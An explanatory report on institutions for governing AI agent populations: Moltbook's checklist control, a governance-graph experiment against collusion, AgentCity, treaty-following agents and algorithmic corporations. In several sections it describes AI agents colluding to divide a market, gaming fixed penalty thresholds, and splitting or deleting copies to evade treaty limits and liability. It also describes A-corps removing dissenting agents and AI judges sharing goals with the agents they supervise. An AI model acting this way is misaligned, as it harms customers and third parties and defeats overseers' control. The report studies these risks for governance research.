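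Li's method is rough. An owner can schedule posts at regular intervals, and an independent agent can look irregular because its computer is often switched off. Other possible signs of human influence, such as advertising, did not match the timing scores. Li used the shutdown to check the method, but the account is inconsistent about whether the agents with human help or the autonomous agents returned first.

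Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, although agents can run at any hour. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that some people appeared to be posing as agents. The breach had exposed a flaw that let anyone post as any agent. The manifestos are therefore poor evidence of what agents would write on their own, although many ordinary posts and comments probably did come from agents.

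Moltbook's operators did govern the agents on the site, however. An agent that joined added the site to its regular schedule, and every 30 minutes it fetched a checklist from the site's server and carried out the steps. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instructions to identify six changes and compared behaviour before and after. Limits on posting and filters on content worked immediately. Advice to upvote good posts had no effect until the operators made it a step in the checklist. When they redesigned the checklist after 1 March, the number of posts per day fell by half.

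The people who edited that file had more power over the agents than any republic the agents founded. They could change the behaviour of tens of thousands of agents within an hour, without a vote, and the agents could not amend it.

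## Institutions proposed for populations of AI agents

Moltbook's operators ended up governing its agents through a checklist. Others have deliberately designed institutions for AI agents, which differ mainly in who writes the rules, who detects breaches and who can punish them.

Some of this work responds to a Google DeepMind research agenda called distributional AGI safety. As Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Institutional AI*, the agenda rests on the idea that general intelligence may first appear in a network of specialised agents that share tools and delegate work to one another, rather than in one very capable model. Tests of single agents would then miss collusion and other dangers that arise when agents interact, and it would be hard to tell which agent had caused a joint failure. The DeepMind researchers propose markets that reward safe behaviour, identities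 that agents cannot forge, records that nobody can alter, and smart contracts, which are programs on a shared ledger that carry out an agreement automatically.

### Penalties outside the agents

Pierucci and colleagues take up this agenda with an institution that does not depend on the agents' values. They expect capable agents to learn goals that their developers did not intend, and to set aside instructions that get in the way. The institution therefore leaves the agents as they are and changes what their actions cost. It has three parts:

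- The **governance graph** lists the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined and suspended, and the permitted moves between them. Each move has a trigger, a penalty, a duration and a waiting period before it can happen again.
- The **manifest** is a public file that sets out the rules in a form that programs can read.
- The **governance engine** enforces the rules. Its Oracle compares the agents' public actions and messages with the manifest, and its Controller changes an offender's standing and imposes the penalty.

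The format of the rules comes from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. A complete rule states whom it applies to, what action it concerns, whether that action is required, permitted or forbidden, under which conditions, and what happens to anyone who disobeys. "Firms must choose their quantities independently" has no penalty, so Crawford and Ostrom would call it a norm. Pierucci and colleagues argue that training and prompts give agents only norms, which agents may override under pressure, whereas the manifest adds the penalty.

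The designer also decides how many standings the graph has. If agents can only be active or suspended, a small slip brings the same penalty as a planned cartel, and an aggressive agent may accept occasional suspensions and keep breaking the rules. Extra standings make penalties more proportionate but make the system harder for agents to understand and for auditors to check. Pierucci and colleagues also recommend giving agents ways to regain good standing, so that offenders have a reason to stop.

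The designers claim that this approach copes better with large populations. Two agents that behave well separately may behave badly together, so a thorough test of 1,000 agents would have to cover 499,500 pairs. The designers need to check the graph only once, and then monitor each agent's standing. This comparison is too favourable to the graph, because a penalty deters only if it outweighs the gain from a breach, and that gain may grow as agents join. The Oracle must also recognise new kinds of misconduct as agents invent them. Whoever writes the manifest holds the power, since the agents have no vote on it.

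### A test on firms that collude

In a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the design in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold two products over many rounds. They could not send each other messages, but they saw each other's past output and kept notes on their own plans.

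The set-up follows a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which prices and production costs give firms a reason to collude. Each product's price is 100 minus half its total output. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm.

| | Each firm's output of its cheaper product | Each firm's output of the other product | Price of each product | Each firm's profit per round |
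|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 47 | 27 | 63 | 1,444 |
| Each firm makes only its cheaper product | 60 | 0 | 70 | 1,800 |

When firms divide the market, each gains 356 a round and customers pay more. Firms can settle into this arrangement by watching each other's output.

The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the agents tried to maximise profit. In the second, their prompts also contained a written ban on collusion. In the third, the governance graph was in force, and each firm received a notice every round of its standing and what the institution was monitoring. Fines were 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, depending on the firm's record, with a minimum of $200. A firm could earn relief through two consecutive rounds of better conduct.

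With the numbers above, the lowest fine would take 630 of a colluding firm's 1,800. Collusion would still be profitable unless the firm expected a fine in more than 56 per cent of rounds. At the middle rate, the fine would be 1,350 and a 27 per cent chance of it would deter the firm, so fines need to be heavier when the Oracle catches collusion less often.

The researchers ran each condition 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six possible pairings. They scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), based on how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each product's market became, compared with ordinary competition.

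| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Firms' total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents scored higher with it (3.60) than without it (2.93). With the graph, the score fell in all six pairings.

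The threat of punishment was not enough by itself, as the institution took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Some of the drop in profit may have come from these fines, so the drop does not show that customers paid less. The Oracle also monitored concentration and specialisation, the same two features that determine the score, so firms may have learned to avoid those signs without competing much harder on price. Customer prices would have been a better test because the Oracle did not monitor them directly.

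Here the institution broke up an agreement between agents, but it could also enforce one if the manifest penalised breaches of a treaty instead of signs of a cartel. The Controller would then enforce the treaty as the game's program enforced the contracts in CoopEval.

### Agents that write laws and people who judge

An operator can impose a manifest on its own agents, but nobody has that authority over agents with many different owners. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a government for such agents on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Ruan and Zhang worry that a society of agents could plan, carry out and evaluate its work without any person being able to see how. They propose a separation of powers to prevent this: agents make the laws, ordinary software carries them out and people judge the results.

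The agents' laws are smart contracts that assign tasks, budgets, deadlines and quality standards. Higher-level contracts set the procedure for making these laws. People write the foundational contracts, which rank highest and which agents cannot change. Agents therefore decide what work gets done, but people set the rules for evaluating it, such as how quickly a reputation changes and how many agents must take part in a vote.

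A law starts as a proposal, which the agents debate and vote on by ranking the options. Ruan and Zhang want voting methods that choose the option that would beat each of the others head to head, if there is one. Suppose 40 per cent of agents rank three budgets in the order A, B, C, another 35 per cent rank them C, B, A, and the remaining 25 per cent rank them B, C, A. If each agent voted only for its favourite, A would win with 40 per cent. But 60 per cent prefer B to A, and 65 per cent prefer B to C, so B is the better compromise. Ruan and Zhang cite a survey of 52 systems of language model agents, in which 68 per cent let one agent decide or counted only first choices, and none used a method of this kind.

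After a vote, a clerk agent called the Codifier turns the result into a smart contract, and the system checks the law against four criteria before it takes effect. Other agents then compete to do the work, and their reputations affect who gets it. Software can freeze suspicious work without waiting for a person. Human judges can see records of the vote and of what happened. Every agent has a human owner who receives its rewards and penalties.

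The Codifier has a sensitive job. In Rehm's fishery, a law that promised a fair lottery contained code that favoured some agents over others. Ruan and Zhang bar clerks from voting or holding a financial stake, but the system's founders provide the clerks, whom the agents have to trust. Ruan and Zhang leave electing clerks for later work.

Ruan and Zhang's central claim is that if each agent answers to its owner, and most owners are reasonable, the whole society will serve human interests. The Cournot market is a counterexample, because both agents served their firms well and the firms profited at their customers' expense. An owner has little reason to correct an agent that makes money by harming outsiders, so the people who judge agents would have to represent those outsiders too.

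To test the claim, Ruan and Zhang designed and pre-registered an experiment in which 50 to 1,000 agents share a limited pool of resources. Their benchmark is Ostrom's experiments with people, in which groups achieved 37 per cent of the possible gain when they could not communicate, and 97 to 100 per cent when they could talk repeatedly and impose their own sanctions. They also report a 2025 replication with language models, in which agents achieved 100 per cent with agreements and sanctions but failed when they could only talk.

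### Agents that keep their states' treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* (2025), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, concerns treaties between human states that use AI agents. Each state would deploy agents that follow its instructions but refuse any action that would break a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would identify the provisions that the action might breach and the plausible readings of each. It would refuse if the chance of a breach was higher than the treaty allowed.

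States might want this because agents that are loyal but lawless make a state's promises hard to believe. Such an agent might break a treaty without an order whenever it thought this would help its state. Other governments could not tell whether anyone had ordered the breach, and might assume that someone had. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, leak them or fear prosecution, but an agent has much less reason to do any of these. Limits built into the agents could also reduce the need for inspections, which states often resist because inspectors may learn their secrets.

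Agents interpreting a treaty could apply the usual rules of international law, which look at the ordinary meaning of the words in light of the treaty's purpose, and at how the parties have applied it. However, a state could mislead the agents by publishing false accounts of past practice. The paper cites a network of pro-Russian websites that put out up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence language models. Tests found that leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33 per cent of the time. Where a text has several defensible readings, each state's agents may also choose the one that favours their own side. The parties could instead write special rules of interpretation and set up a tribunal to rule on disputes and, in advance, on hypothetical cases. This would give the agents decisions to consult and keep the final authority with people.

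The paper holds the state that deployed an AI agent responsible if the agent breaches a treaty. International law does not yet clearly treat an autonomous agent's conduct as its state's, but the paper argues that existing rules could cover it, because the agent depends completely on computing power that the state supplies and the state can stop it at any moment. Giving agents legal personality under international law would make things worse by separating them from the states that made the promise. A treaty could also declare each party responsible for its agents, which would stop an agent from reasoning that it is free to act because it never signed the treaty.

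To check that another state's agents obey a treaty, inspectors could monitor energy use at data centres and confirm that a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, match those of an approved model. Agents could also be required to connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare their legal judgements with those of an independent agent. States might still hide data centres, use agents that private companies nominally run, or replace an approved model with a new version. An agent's written legal reasoning is also weak evidence, because it may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. In a team, each agent may decide that its own small step is legal while the team as a whole breaks the treaty. According to the paper, the agents of late 2025 were too unreliable for the scheme.

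The treaty limits how the agents carry out instructions, but they do not negotiate it, agree to it or gain from it. In a treaty between AI groups, the groups would make the promise and could later decide to break it. This difference matters less if people cannot verify what the agents are following, as the leaders who signed the supposed arms-control treaty in one of the AI Futures Project's scenarios could not.

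### Which AI made the promise?

A treaty needs parties that others can recognise later. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a hypothetical case to show why this is difficult with AI agents. A person lets an AI agent improve their home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's models and sends out a cluster of cheap agents to examine the router. Three months later, the FBI asks why the house has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the cheap agents no longer exist, and no one can identify the agent that approved the connection.

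Arbel and colleagues distinguish *thin* identification, which connects each action to a human who may have to answer for it, from *thick* identification, which tells AI agents apart by finding lasting units with coherent goals. Thin identification is enough when a person could have prevented the harm. But agents make many decisions that no person reviews, and they may pursue goals of their own. To deter such an agent, a penalty has to affect the agent that misbehaved or something it cares about.

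Treaties between AI groups need thick identification even more. Suppose a group promises to use no more than 40 units of compute and then splits in two. If each half may use 40 units, the group has doubled its allowance by splitting. If they must share 40, someone has to decide how much each gets. If the group instead merges with another that promised nothing, the new system may deny that the promise binds it. A group could also assign a breach to temporary copies and delete them before they can be penalized.

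Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people own and AIs run. It could own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. An AI could act for it only with a secure digital certificate, and an AI manager that held the certificate could give other agents limited permissions. According to *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), the owners would have to disclose who they are and publicly record any change of ownership, which would provide "thin identification" of the people behind the AIs.

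Arbel and colleagues expect thick identification to develop because agents need resources, above all compute, whatever their goals. If A-corps hold those resources, a manager that gives control to an agent with different goals may lose them. Managers will therefore share power only with agents that share their goals, and A-corps whose managers choose badly will run out of money and compute. In the long run, each surviving A-corp should behave like a single agent, so fining it reduces the resources of whoever controls it.

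Arbel and colleagues are concerned with liability for harm, but A-corps would also suit treaties. The promise would bind the A-corp and everything it owned, however many agents ran it. In the example, the limit of 40 units would apply to the A-corp's total use, so copying or replacing its agents would not affect the limit. The law would still need a rule for A-corps that divide or merge.

This works only if agents cannot easily get compute elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues expect that the law will have to require A-corps because too few people would adopt them voluntarily. An A-corp also cannot lose more than it has. If it owns 10 units of compute and can gain 30 by breaking a treaty, the threat of losing everything will not deter it. The other party could ask for a deposit of more than 30 units before signing, or refuse to deal with A-corps that own too little.

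### Gaming, enforcement and oversight

Agents may learn to satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose. In the Cournot experiment, firms could get relief from penalties only when market concentration, measured for two firms as the sum of their squared market shares, was 0.65 or lower. A firm with 77 per cent of a market and a rival with 23 per cent just meet this condition, whereas competition in the earlier example would give shares of about 64 and 36 per cent. Firms could therefore keep dividing the market to some extent and still pass, unless the Oracle detected this through another signal.

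Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that agents may exploit fixed thresholds. They propose attacking the rules to find loopholes, then publishing each revision so that anyone can see what changed. This helps only if the designers find most loopholes before the agents do. A tribunal that considers a treaty's purpose could catch evasions that a threshold misses, but it would have to use judgement.

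Because some rules require judgement, it matters who enforces them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' Oracle uses no language model. It calculates statistics from public figures, so agents cannot persuade it to rule in their favour. Such a program can detect whether a group used more than 40 units of compute, but not whether it negotiated in good faith. An AI judge could, but it might share blind spots or goals with the agents it supervises, especially if they all run on the same model. Human judges would avoid that problem but might not keep up with the cases. In the Oracle's tests, 90 short runs with two firms each produced 427 fines, and an economy with millions of agents would produce far more. A reasonable division of labour would have software penalise measurable breaches, AI judges decide minor disputes, and people hear appeals and check a random sample of the other decisions.

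Institutions that help agents work together may also make them harder for people to control. An A-corp would tend to push out agents that do not share its managers' goals. If those goals differ from the owner's, the agents most likely to object or warn the owner would be among the first removed. Arbel and colleagues answer that a coherent A-corp will still obey the law to protect its assets, even if none of its agents cares about the law. That holds while courts can seize those assets, but becomes less certain as A-corps control more of the economy.

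Ruan and Zhang argue that their system would make oversight easier, since agents' reasoning is opaque but the laws they write are public code. They measure inspectability as the share of connections between programs that a person can see, which is 100 per cent on a public ledger. But the programs' internal workings would stay hidden, and people might not examine the connections they can see. A thousand programs with ten connections each would have 10,000 connections, and Ruan and Zhang consider it infeasible for people to inspect every one when the number is far above 1,000. People would probably ask an AI to summarise the laws. A constitution could make the agents' laws lapse unless a person renewed them, but that person might rely only on the summary.
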